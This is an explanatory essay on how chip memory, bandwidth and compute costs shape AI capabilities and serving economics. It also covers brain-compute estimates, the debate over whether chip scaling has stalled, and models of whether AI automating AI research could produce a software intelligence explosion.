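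In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that people cannot always find the best action, because comparing every option would take more time and thought than they have. Simon called this bounded rationality but never defined exactly what people do instead. Tom Griffiths, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, says that Simon left this vague on purpose (Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, a talk on human and machine intelligence). The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a more exact standard, bounded optimality, which requires the best program that a particular machine can run. In Griffiths's version, each program gets a score:

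score = expected value of the actions it leads to − cost of running it

A rational mind runs the program with the highest score, even if a mind with more time or memory would act better.

This can make a biased method the right one. Suppose somebody decides whether to play Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, by imagining possible outcomes. If they imagine each outcome as often as it would really happen, they need to imagine 38 outcomes to be 99.9 percent sure of including the bullet. Griffiths explains that imagining outcomes in proportion to their probability multiplied by their importance is more efficient. If dying matters 1,000 times as much as surviving the turn, 99.5 percent of the imagined outcomes will include the bullet, so one or two are enough. People who think this way will worry too much about dangers such as sharks, but they will make most decisions quickly and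 well. The shortcut is unnecessary for a computer that can check a million outcomes.

In later work, Griffiths traces much of human intelligence to limits on time, computation and communication. People live for a few decades, so they have to learn from few examples. They cannot enlarge their brains, so they break problems into parts. They can share what they know only through slow channels such as speech, so they developed teaching and writing. AI has much looser limits. A training run can include more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes, and developers can add chips. Copying everything a model has learned takes minutes. These looser limits gave developers an easier way to make models useful, which may be one reason models learned so much before they could learn well on the job.

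Speed also matters, because neurons can send at most a few hundred signals a second, while a chip can do 1,000 steps in a millionth of a second. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency*, a *LessWrong* post, points out that evolution would probably not have found a way of seeing that needed 1,000 steps in a row for each image, even if it used less computation overall, because an animal would have to wait too long.

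Engineers may still have something to learn from brains. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Tom Griffiths*, Griffiths says that birds and jets both have to deal with aerodynamics, in answer to the common criticism that copying birds held back the development of aircraft. He expects to find an equivalent for intelligence in the abstract problems that people and machines both face. If he is right, AI and people could share many principles but still have very different strengths.

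### What developers have to trade

Developers with a fixed amount of training compute have to choose between a larger model and more data. A common approximation is

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

With 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a company could train a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, or one with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion. According to Sarah Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff*, an essay on the limits of chips, GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 to 400 billion tokens. That is about two tokens per parameter. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that about 20 tokens per parameter would have been a better use of the compute.

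Brains are closer to the other extreme. A brain has around 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, but a 32-year-old has lived for only about 10^9 seconds, so they have about 100,000 synapses for every second of experience. This comparison is crude, because a second of experience contains far more raw data than a token. But people learn to speak from perhaps a few hundred million words, while language models need trillions. It makes sense for people to learn as much as possible from each example, and for AI companies to use more examples instead.

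Developers also choose how to divide compute between training a model and running it. Producing one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model matches the larger one after training on 40 trillion tokens. Training it then takes twice as much compute as training the larger model, but running it takes half as much, so it uses less compute overall once the company has served more than 60 trillion tokens. A company with a billion users should therefore train a smaller model for longer than a company that only wants to set a record.

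Alternatively, the company can leave the model unchanged and let it write out more reasoning for each question. This works well for attacking a famous conjecture, because a mathematician needs only one proof, but it becomes expensive when the model has to answer a billion questions about recipes.

Developers can also store each number less precisely. Models used to need 16 bits for each parameter, and many now use 8 or 4. A chip with 288 gigabytes of memory can hold 144 billion parameters at 16 bits or 576 billion at 4 bits, so developers often choose between a small model with precise numbers and a large one with rough ones. Four bits allow at most 16 different values. In one common format, the only values from 2 to 4 are 2, 3 and 4, so a parameter of 2.4 becomes 2, an error of 17 percent. The large model often still performs better, because each output adds up thousands of products and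 many of the errors cancel. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), Tim Dettmers, who worked out which formats waste the least memory, says that Nvidia later built his findings into its Blackwell chips.

A model doesn't have to use all its parameters for every token. A "mixture of experts" contains many small networks and a router that sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek's V3 model, released at the end of 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. That cuts the arithmetic by a factor of 18, but the hardware still has to hold all 671 billion in memory.

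### The memory limit

To write one token, a chip has to fetch every active parameter from memory and use it in a calculation. Both steps set a limit:

tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes of active parameters

tokens per second for all users ≤ FLOP per second / (2 × active parameters)

Nvidia's Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*. Nvidia advertises 50 × 10^15 FLOP per second at 4-bit precision, but this assumes the chip can skip some multiplications. Wccftech, a hardware news site, gives 35 × 10^15 for training, which is probably a safer figure.

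If a model uses 100 billion parameters for every token and stores them at 4 bits each, they take up 50 gigabytes. A Rubin chip can read them all from memory 440 times a second, so one user gets at most 440 tokens a second. The chip can do enough arithmetic for 175,000 tokens a second, so serving only one user would leave more than 99.7 percent of that capacity unused.

The way around this is to serve many people together. Once the chip has fetched a parameter, it can use it for every user's next token before fetching another. If renting the chip costs $10 an hour (an invented price), the results are as follows:

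| Users at once | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 440 | $6.31 |
| 10 | 440 | 4,400 | $0.63 |
| 100 | 440 | 44,000 | $0.06 |
| 400 | 438 | 175,000 | $0.016 |
| 1,000 | 175 | 175,000 | $0.016 |

The first 400 users hardly slow each other down, and sharing the hardware among them reduces the price by a factor of 400. Beyond that, users have to share the chip's capacity for arithmetic, so adding more only makes the service slower. Real systems fall well short of these figures, but the pattern explains why a company can sell access to a large model cheaply to millions of people, although running a private copy would be very expensive.

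A mixture of experts needs even more simultaneous users to run efficiently. Suppose a model has 256 experts and each token uses 8 of them at random. One user's token uses only 3 percent of the experts, but the tokens of 100 users together use about 96 percent, so the chips have to fetch nearly the whole model. With DeepSeek V3's proportions, it would take about 7,200 users at once, instead of 400, to keep Rubin's arithmetic units busy. Dettmers argues that models anyone can download have had less effect than people expected because few of those who download them have enough users to run them efficiently. He thinks better software could solve the problem.

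Long conversations are also costly, because each one needs its own key-value cache, the data a model stores about every earlier token. If the cache takes 50 kilobytes per token, a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 5 gigabytes. With the model loaded, Rubin has room for only 47 such conversations. To generate one token for each of them, it has to read 285 gigabytes from memory, which limits each user to 77 tokens a second and all of them together to about 3,600. The cost per million tokens rises from 1.6 cents to 77 cents, mostly because of the cache.

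Reading takes an AI model much less time than writing the same amount of text. All the tokens of a document exist before the model starts, so the chip can process them together, just as it can process tokens from many users. By the same formulas, Rubin could read 10,000 tokens in about 0.06 seconds but would need 23 seconds to write 10,000 for one user. People, by contrast, read only a little faster than they talk. An AI therefore uses its hardware much more efficiently when it searches a thousand contracts than when it has to talk quickly to one person.

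Chipmakers have started to build separate chips for different parts of an AI model's work. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an Nvidia system announced in September 2025 in which some chips read the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and others handle the part that depends on memory. The system gets more done even though no chip in it has become faster.

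Another option is to give up capacity for speed. Hashrate Index lists the Groq 3, a chip that Nvidia sells alongside Rubin, with a bandwidth of about 80 terabytes a second but only about 500 megabytes of memory. Holding the 50-gigabyte model would take 100 of them. Together they could in theory read the whole model 160,000 times a second, but passing data between chips would keep the actual rate far lower. A customer who needs an immediate answer might pay for this, but someone leaving an agent to work overnight probably would not.

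### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*, that research ideas sometimes beat better ones because they suit the chips people already have. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the basic methods by the end of the 1980s, but neural networks need enormous numbers of simple operations, and the processors of the time did only a few at once. Video games then created a market for graphics chips that do thousands of operations in parallel. Dettmers says that AlexNet, the image-recognition program that persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks in 2012, was possible only because of early code for running neural networks on several graphics chips.

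The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, probably benefited in the same way. Earlier language models processed text in order, so they could not start on the thousandth word until they had finished the 999 before it. During training, a transformer processes all 1,000 words at once and compares each with those before it. This takes about half a million comparisons, but a chip with thousands of arithmetic units finishes quickly because it can do many of them at the same time. The advantage disappears when the model writes, because it must then produce one token at a time, and the memory limit applies.

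Dettmers thinks the transformer won on merit. He argues that any useful computation has to combine nearby pieces of information and bring in distant ones, and that the transformer does both in about the simplest possible way. He considers it close to the physical optimum. But chipmakers have also adapted to the transformer. Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem* notes that Rubin contains Nvidia's third-generation "transformer engine". Rival designs now have to compete on hardware that suits the transformer, so it is hard to tell how good they would be on chips designed for them.

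The hardware lottery gives some support to people who expect human-level AI to arrive suddenly. Neural networks were out of fashion for years, then improved very quickly once people ran them on the right chips, and another neglected idea might do the same. This gives Byrnes only limited support, because he expects a brain-like algorithm to run on an ordinary graphics card, which many researchers already have.

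Some recent models fit particular chips closely. The chip analyst Dylan Patel says in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that DeepSeek shaped its experts to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and that the resulting model runs poorly on Google's TPU chips. DeepSeek V3 also sends each token to experts on no more than four servers, because the links between servers are slower than those inside them. Patel adds that OpenAI's models use a smaller share of their parameters for each token than Anthropic's do, so different hardware suits the two companies. He argues that improving models, software and chips together could bring a hundredfold gain. Seven improvements would be enough if each doubled the output and none interfered with another.

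Memory can also determine how large a company's best model is. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, compares the memory available to groups of chips joined by very fast links. The smallest group of Google's Ironwood chips has about 50 terabytes, while a rack of 72 Rubin chips has 21. Nesov expected Google and Anthropic, which both had access to Ironwood, to be able to offer models with tens of trillions of parameters at the end of 2026, ten times as many as before. The companies do not publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders cannot easily check this. If he is right, a delivery of new machines can allow a sudden increase in model size even when the world's total compute grows smoothly.

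### How much computing a brain does

Estimates of how many chips it would take to match a human brain differ enormously. LeCun said in 2024 that it would take 100,000 to a million GPUs, the chips that run most AI, and that this might happen in the next couple of decades (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought one GPU might be enough.

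For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimating the answer. The method he trusted most starts with the brain's parts. If 10^14 synapses each pass on one signal a second, and imitating the effect of a signal takes 10 FLOP, matching the brain takes 10^15 FLOP per second. Different assumptions give anything from 10^13 to 10^17. He also scaled up the computation used by artificial systems that do the work of a part of the brain, such as the retina, but gave the resulting estimates less weight.

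Energy provides a rough upper limit. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts cannot erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain cannot be doing more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second, and it probably does far less.

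Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match what the brain can do, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* gives the speed of an H100 as about 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers. One H100 would be enough for the lower figure and 250,000 for the higher one, so LeCun's claim is near the top of Carlsmith's range or beyond it.

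LeCun and Carlsmith may have been measuring different things. Carlsmith asked how much arithmetic would be enough to do the same tasks, in whatever way worked. LeCun seems to have compared the brain's 10^14 synapses with the number of connections that a GPU can handle. Memory makes the brain look much larger than arithmetic does. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strength of every synapse. He didn't have it, so the program had to recreate the simulated brain's anatomy at each step. Using Rubin's figures, the comparison looks like this:

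| Measure | Amount for one brain | Rubin chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Carlsmith's main estimate | 10^15 FLOP per second | less than one |
| Arithmetic, his upper figure | 10^21 FLOP per second | 29,000 |
| Memory, one byte per synapse | 100 terabytes | about 350 |
| Memory for Izhikevich's simulation | 10,000 terabytes | about 35,000 |

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares brains and computers by communication instead, measured as the number of links in a large network a computer can follow each second. It estimates the brain's performance at 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 links per second, somewhat above the best supercomputers of the time. So a chip could match the brain's arithmetic long before a building full of chips matched its ability to move information. Carlsmith warns that his figures assume enough memory and bandwidth to keep the arithmetic units busy, and the table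 of users above shows that this assumption can be badly wrong.

These differences matter less if AI does not need to work like a brain. Models now do research-level mathematics with far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses, so at least some difficult work does not require a brain's worth of memory. It is unclear whether learning on the job requires that much.

Comparisons of power have similar problems. LeCun put the brain at about 25 watts and a GPU at 500 to 1,000. If matching a brain takes 100,000 GPUs of 1,000 watts each, AI needs four million times as much power as a brain, but if one GPU is enough, it needs only 40 times as much. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) argues that comparing watts is misleading unless we also count output, and proposes measuring energy per token. Someone who talks at 150 words a minute produces about 3.3 tokens a second, so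 the brain uses about 7.5 joules per token. A 1,000-watt chip that writes 100 tokens a second for one user needs 10 joules per token, which is more than the brain, but if it serves 100 users at that speed, it needs only 0.1 joules, which is far less.

### Whether chips have stopped improving

In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers argues that the hardware behind recent AI progress is close to its limits. "Computation is physical", he writes, and the hard part is moving data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but they help much less with fetching numbers from a distant part of the chip or from separate memory. Engineers could easily build a chip that does 10^19 FLOP per second, but no memory could supply it with numbers fast enough.

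Dettmers says that chip performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, he argues, chipmakers have relied on one-time improvements, such as units for multiplying matrices, faster stacked memory, and the moves to 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. Using even fewer bits can add little, since a number needs at least one. He expected improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027 and thought AI had "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". After that, he expected each further gain in performance to cost far more than the last, without better chips to offset the expense.

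He thinks brains have also reached a limit. Cooking let our ancestors get more energy from food and support larger brains, but a pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and he thinks her gut couldn't supply enough energy if they were any bigger. The comparison illustrates his point but doesn't support it very well, because a company can connect a second power station to its data centre.

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the AI company Together AI, replied within a week. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that better software could get much more out of the same hardware, because training runs such as DeepSeek-V3's often used only about 20 percent of the arithmetic their chips could do, and running finished models often used less than 10 percent. He also pointed out that the models in use at the time had trained on old chips. Companies had not yet trained any models on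 clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips.

A company that goes from using 20 percent of its chips' capacity to 40 percent gains as much computing power as it would by buying a second set. Such gains are limited because no company can use more than 100 percent, and some of the unused capacity is not available. A chip that serves one user leaves nearly all its arithmetic capacity idle while it waits for data from memory, and better software cannot make the memory faster.

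Programmers can sometimes use the idle arithmetic capacity, though. In speculative decoding, which Fu discussed with Dettmers on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. If three tokens are right on average, the chip fetches the large model from memory once instead of three times, so memory speed limits it less and the user gets the answer up to three times as fast.

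People have underestimated such workarounds before. Sarah Constantin reported around 2023 that chips' arithmetic had become 90,000 times faster in 20 years (77 percent a year), while memory bandwidth had grown only 30-fold (19 percent a year). Constantin calculated that if memory were the main constraint, the compute for training the largest models could grow only threefold by 2030, and GPT-5 might not arrive until 2040. OpenAI released it in 2025. Constantin had also listed likely workarounds, including stacked memory and algorithms that fetch data less often, and companies used them.

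Dettmers's claim that GPUs no longer improve has not held up well in 2026. Wccftech reports that Rubin does 3.5 times as much training arithmetic as Blackwell and has 2.8 times the bandwidth. Blackwell could already use 4-bit numbers, so Nvidia did not get this gain by cutting precision further. But Dettmers was talking about performance for a given cost, and a Rubin chip may cost much more than a Blackwell one. Epoch AI estimates that chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, which suggests they are still improving, but slowly.

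His point about memory was stronger. Blackwell could do about 1,250 FLOP for each byte it fetched, while Rubin can do about 1,600, so the arithmetic units are even harder to keep busy. In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, slides from a Stanford lecture, Hennessy (2026) makes the related point that parallel work can hide the delay before data arrives but cannot make up for too little bandwidth. Hennessy also says that each new generation of transistors takes longer to arrive than the last, and that demand for computing is growing faster than GPUs improve. Companies have made up the difference by buying more chips.

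Rack-level gains have continued, as Dettmers expected for 2026. Jon Peddie Research reports Nvidia's claim that a complete Rubin system can do up to 10 times as much agent work as Blackwell for the same energy. Nvidia measured this on its own test with a two-trillion-parameter mixture of experts, the kind of model that benefits most from a whole rack, so customers with other workloads may gain less.

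Fu was right that better-trained models were on the way. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Huang said in September that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Dettmers had suggested in December 2025 that AI progress might be reaching a plateau. The next year brought the fastest progress so far, in mathematics, software and cybersecurity. The one or two years in his forecast are not over, but AI progress showed no sign of slowing in the first year.

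The 13-fold yearly fall in the price of AI also supports Fu's view. Better chips explain only a factor of 1.3. Most of the remaining factor of ten probably comes from better training, smaller models and software that uses the chips more fully.

A deeper problem with Dettmers's argument is that a small fall in a model's error rate can make a large difference to what it can do, as in the example of the 20-step task. He says that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources, which is roughly true of average error under scaling laws. Even if he is right about the resources each improvement needs, a few more improvements could be enough. His conclusion also depends on a strict definition of AGI, which requires a system to do physical work as well, and he doubts that robots will ever have enough affordable data to learn from.

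Dettmers and Fu disagree less about AI's usefulness than the titles of their pieces suggest. A month after his essay, Dettmers told people to use agents or be left behind, and Fu said that agents could already help with low-level GPU code, one of the hardest kinds of programming.

### Which abilities become cheap first

Because of the memory limit, one Rubin chip can work on 400 attempts at a proof in nearly the same time as one. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 98 percent. This helps only if there is a quick way to pick out the successful attempt. A proof checker does this automatically, but almost nobody could do it quickly for 400 business plans. Mathematics and programming suit this hardware unusually well, which is probably part of why AI became so good at them first.

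The chip is poorly suited to learning on the job, at least in the most obvious form, where each user's copy of the model changes its own parameters as it learns. The chip could no longer fetch one set of parameters for everyone. In the earlier example, it would have room for only five copies of the model, and its total output would stay at 440 tokens a second however many people used it. Each million tokens would cost $6.31 instead of 1.6 cents. An AI that learned as well as a new employee could therefore exist and still cost about 400 times as much to run as one that did not.

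Developers can lower the cost by giving each user a small set of extra parameters and sharing the rest. If each set takes up 100 megabytes, 400 users need 90 gigabytes in total, and the cost is about 2.8 cents per million tokens. Dettmers and colleagues have already adapted a model to one organisation's code with roughly a few days of computing on a single GPU. Small sets may not hold everything an employee learns in a year, but they can grow as memory gets cheaper, so this ability would arrive gradually.

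Dwarkesh Patel's idea of copies that pool what they learn would avoid this problem, because all users would share one improved model. Hardware therefore favours an AI that learns from everybody at once over one that learns a single workplace. If developers could pool this learning reliably, they could offer the improved model to every user at the old price, and it could spread very quickly.

A robot that is about to drop a glass cannot wait for a response from a distant data centre, so it needs its own chip. That chip runs on a battery and serves only one user, so its cost cannot be spread across many users as a data-centre chip's can. LeCun similarly said in 2024 that human-level AI would need much more efficient hardware to become ubiquitous. Physical skills could therefore stay expensive for years after office skills become cheap, even if the software for both were ready at the same time.

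A new chip can also make several abilities affordable at once. Suppose firms will pay $10 for a certain kind of task and AI can do it for $25, nearly all of which pays for moving data. A chip with 2.8 times the memory bandwidth at the same rent would cut the cost to about $9. Every other $10 task that AI could do for less than $28, with nearly all of that also spent on moving data, would become worth automating in the same year. Tasks that depend on battery power or a large private memory would have to wait for some other improvement.

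## Whether AI doing AI research turns gradual progress into a jump

Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones, so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Few researchers would now call it unquestionable. Each improvement makes the machine better at finding the next one, but the next one may be harder to find, and whether an explosion follows depends on which effect is stronger.

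Good's machine could redesign everything, including its chips, but new chips need factories that take years to build. Recent versions of the argument usually leave out new chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine AI that can do all the research at an AI company, and ask what happens if the company never gets another chip. If the software still improves faster and faster, they call it a software intelligence explosion.

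They explain the idea with an invented example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of AIs keeps growing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half, the second takes six weeks and the third about five. If that pattern continued forever, all the doublings would happen within the first eight months.

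### How quickly ideas get harder to find

The quantity that separates the two cases is r, the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Software is then proportional to

(total research effort so far)^r

so each doubling of the software takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last. When AI supplies all the effort, each doubling of the software also doubles the workforce. The time for each doubling is therefore

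2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times the time for the one before. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the results are:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings (a 32-fold improvement) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 930 days |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 296 days |
| 1 | the same | 150 days |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 84 days |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | 73 days |

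At r = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in 102 days, which is impossible. Fixed hardware limits how far software can improve, so r must eventually fall to zero. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect that limit to be only slightly above the level of the first AI that can replace human researchers. An r below 1 does not rule out rapid change. In the table, progress at r = 0.7 slows from the start, but software still improves 32-fold within a year.

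Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the work, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. Forethought collects these estimates, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
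| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is very rough. It comes from dividing the typical yearly improvement in algorithms (28 percent) by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees (about 7 percent). Even the estimate for image recognition, which Eth and Davidson consider more relevant than the other figures from Epoch AI, has a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. If the first doubling took a month, a thousandfold improvement would take about two years at the bottom of that range and three months at the top.

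Eth and Davidson raise their guess to between 1 and 4 because these estimates miss some kinds of improvement, such as new abilities and better ways of using a finished model. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because the estimates come from years in which researchers kept getting more computing power. The final range allows for either a slowdown or an explosion.

A newer estimate is right on the boundary. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume both triple every year, which gives exactly 1. But they also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would give 2.1.

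### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that people who predict an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth they assume. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) describes a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. Thorstad says that such claims need unusually strong evidence, and that a period of rapid growth is not enough. For example, world population also grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model that extended the trend predicted an infinite population by 2026.

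Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find in almost every field. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Moore's law, the regular doubling of what chips can do, held from 1971 to 2014 only because chipmakers put in far more labour and money. By 2014, each unit of research produced one eighteenth as much progress as in 1971.

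The Moore's law example is weaker than it looks, because r already allows for ideas getting harder to find. An 18-fold increase in effort is about 4.2 doublings. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they doubled about 21 times over that period, which gives an r of about 5. Davidson's own estimates for computer hardware are similar, at 5 to 7. So r can be well above 1 even when research becomes much less productive. Better chips could not speed up chip research the way AI could speed up AI research, because they did not do the engineers' jobs.

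Thorstad's point about sustained growth is harder to answer. He notes that supporters of the idea often have in mind a machine 100 or 1,000 times as intelligent as a person, which would be roughly 7 to 10 doublings if intelligence could be measured that way. No estimate of r covers AI much more capable than today's, and running twice as many copies of an AI does not make any of them twice as intelligent. He is right that Good's "unquestionably" was unjustified. But a claim of only a few doublings within months is much less extraordinary, and those doublings could be dangerous even if growth then stopped.

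### Experiments need chips

AI researchers usually have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. If the number of chips is fixed, a million new AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for a turn. Economists often describe this kind of problem with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (0.5 K^ρ + 0.5 L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, all set to 1 at today's level. The two 0.5s give compute and labour equal weight. The parameter ρ describes how well one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with fixed compute the speed can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ):

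| ρ | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

Epoch AI used a figure of about −0.4 from American manufacturing, which would limit AI progress to about six times its present speed. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson answers that factories are a poor guide. Studies of them measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. The ratio of labour to equipment in these studies also typically varies only about twofold, so using them to predict the effect of a thousand times as much labour requires an enormous extrapolation.

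Davidson also points out that experiments need less compute when algorithms improve, so a company can run more of them on the same chips. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, so the world can run fewer experiments close in size to the largest runs than it could ten years ago. Davidson says software progress did not slow over that period, as it should have if, as a sceptic could argue, only experiments of that size matter.

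He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. The table shows that the speed-up varies little across this range with ten times the labour, but varies from 32-fold to unlimited with unlimited labour. Davidson gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could provide the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in less than a year.

Another obstacle is that a large model can take months to train. Forethought suggests that companies could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and still allow a tenfold increase in effective compute. Training time would therefore probably delay an explosion more than prevent it.

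### Attempts to measure the bottleneck

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily labour can replace compute. They collected 27 yearly observations of wages, staff numbers, chip prices and computing use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company buys much more of whichever input becomes relatively cheap, the two are probably good substitutes.

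They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). A value above 1 means there is no ceiling, and a value of 0 means that extra labour is useless without extra compute. Using the same data, their first model gave 2.58, which implies no bottleneck, and their second gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean a total bottleneck.

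The results differ because the two models use different measures of compute. The first uses raw compute, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substituting compute for labor. The second uses the number of experiments as large as the company's biggest training runs. The cost of each one rose faster than wages, yet companies kept paying for them, which suggests that researchers could not do without them.

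The data cannot show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You put experiments at 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs at 10 percent. A constant error would change the results little, but if the ratio changed over time, both results could be wrong.

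Nobody had settled the question by late 2026. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, or at least asking managers how much doubling each would help. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models how AI labour can replace human labour in research but deliberately leaves out experiments.

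Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 OpenAI announcement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently thought more AI labour was worth having, even if that left less compute for other uses. But a share can grow 100-fold only if it starts at 1 percent or less, so the figure does not show what happens once AI labour is plentiful.

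### Gains that appear only at large scale

Even if AI researchers have enough chips for their experiments, the algorithms they find may need ever larger training runs to be useful. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by training small models with and without the main inventions of the period. They could account for less than a tenfold gain.

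Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that help more as models grow. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text in order, to transformers. In the paper's experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the performance target rose. Extending that trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the paper uses as typical of notable models in 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage. The other change, training on more data for each parameter, contributes a factor of 3.7. Improvements that help equally at every size contribute only a factor of 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,360, and the two that depend on model size account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

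These figures are extrapolated a long way from experiments in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better data, and they left out reasoning models. But if the figures are roughly right, past software progress depended heavily on growing compute, and the estimates of r from that period are too high for a world with fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach's group found this kind of progress to be 2.5-fold a year at large scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. With research effort tripling each year, r would be about 0.8 at large scale and 0.4 at small scale.

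Cunningham and colleagues offer a possible reply. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they knew that compute would keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a fixed number of chips, and no way to test methods that needed more chips than existed. AI told to improve itself on fixed hardware would search for methods that get the most from the chips it has. This is plausible, but there is little evidence yet of how much such a search would find.

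The same result gives some support to people who expect sudden progress. The transformer accounts for 72 percent of the gain on the logarithmic scale, more than everything else in the study combined. An invention that depends on scale can also look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers might not discover how good it is until somebody pays for a large training run.

### Davidson's models

Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff allowed hardware to change. It included spending on chips, research into better chips and research into software, with AI gradually taking over more of the tasks. In the model, each automated task sped up the automation of the rest, so progress accelerated well before AI could do everything. A commenter on *The AI explosion might never happen*, a *LessWrong* post, noted that software in the model typically improved by several factors of ten within a year of AGI before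 levelling off. The commenter suspected that even this was too slow, because the model might treat a superintelligent researcher as no better than a human-level one.

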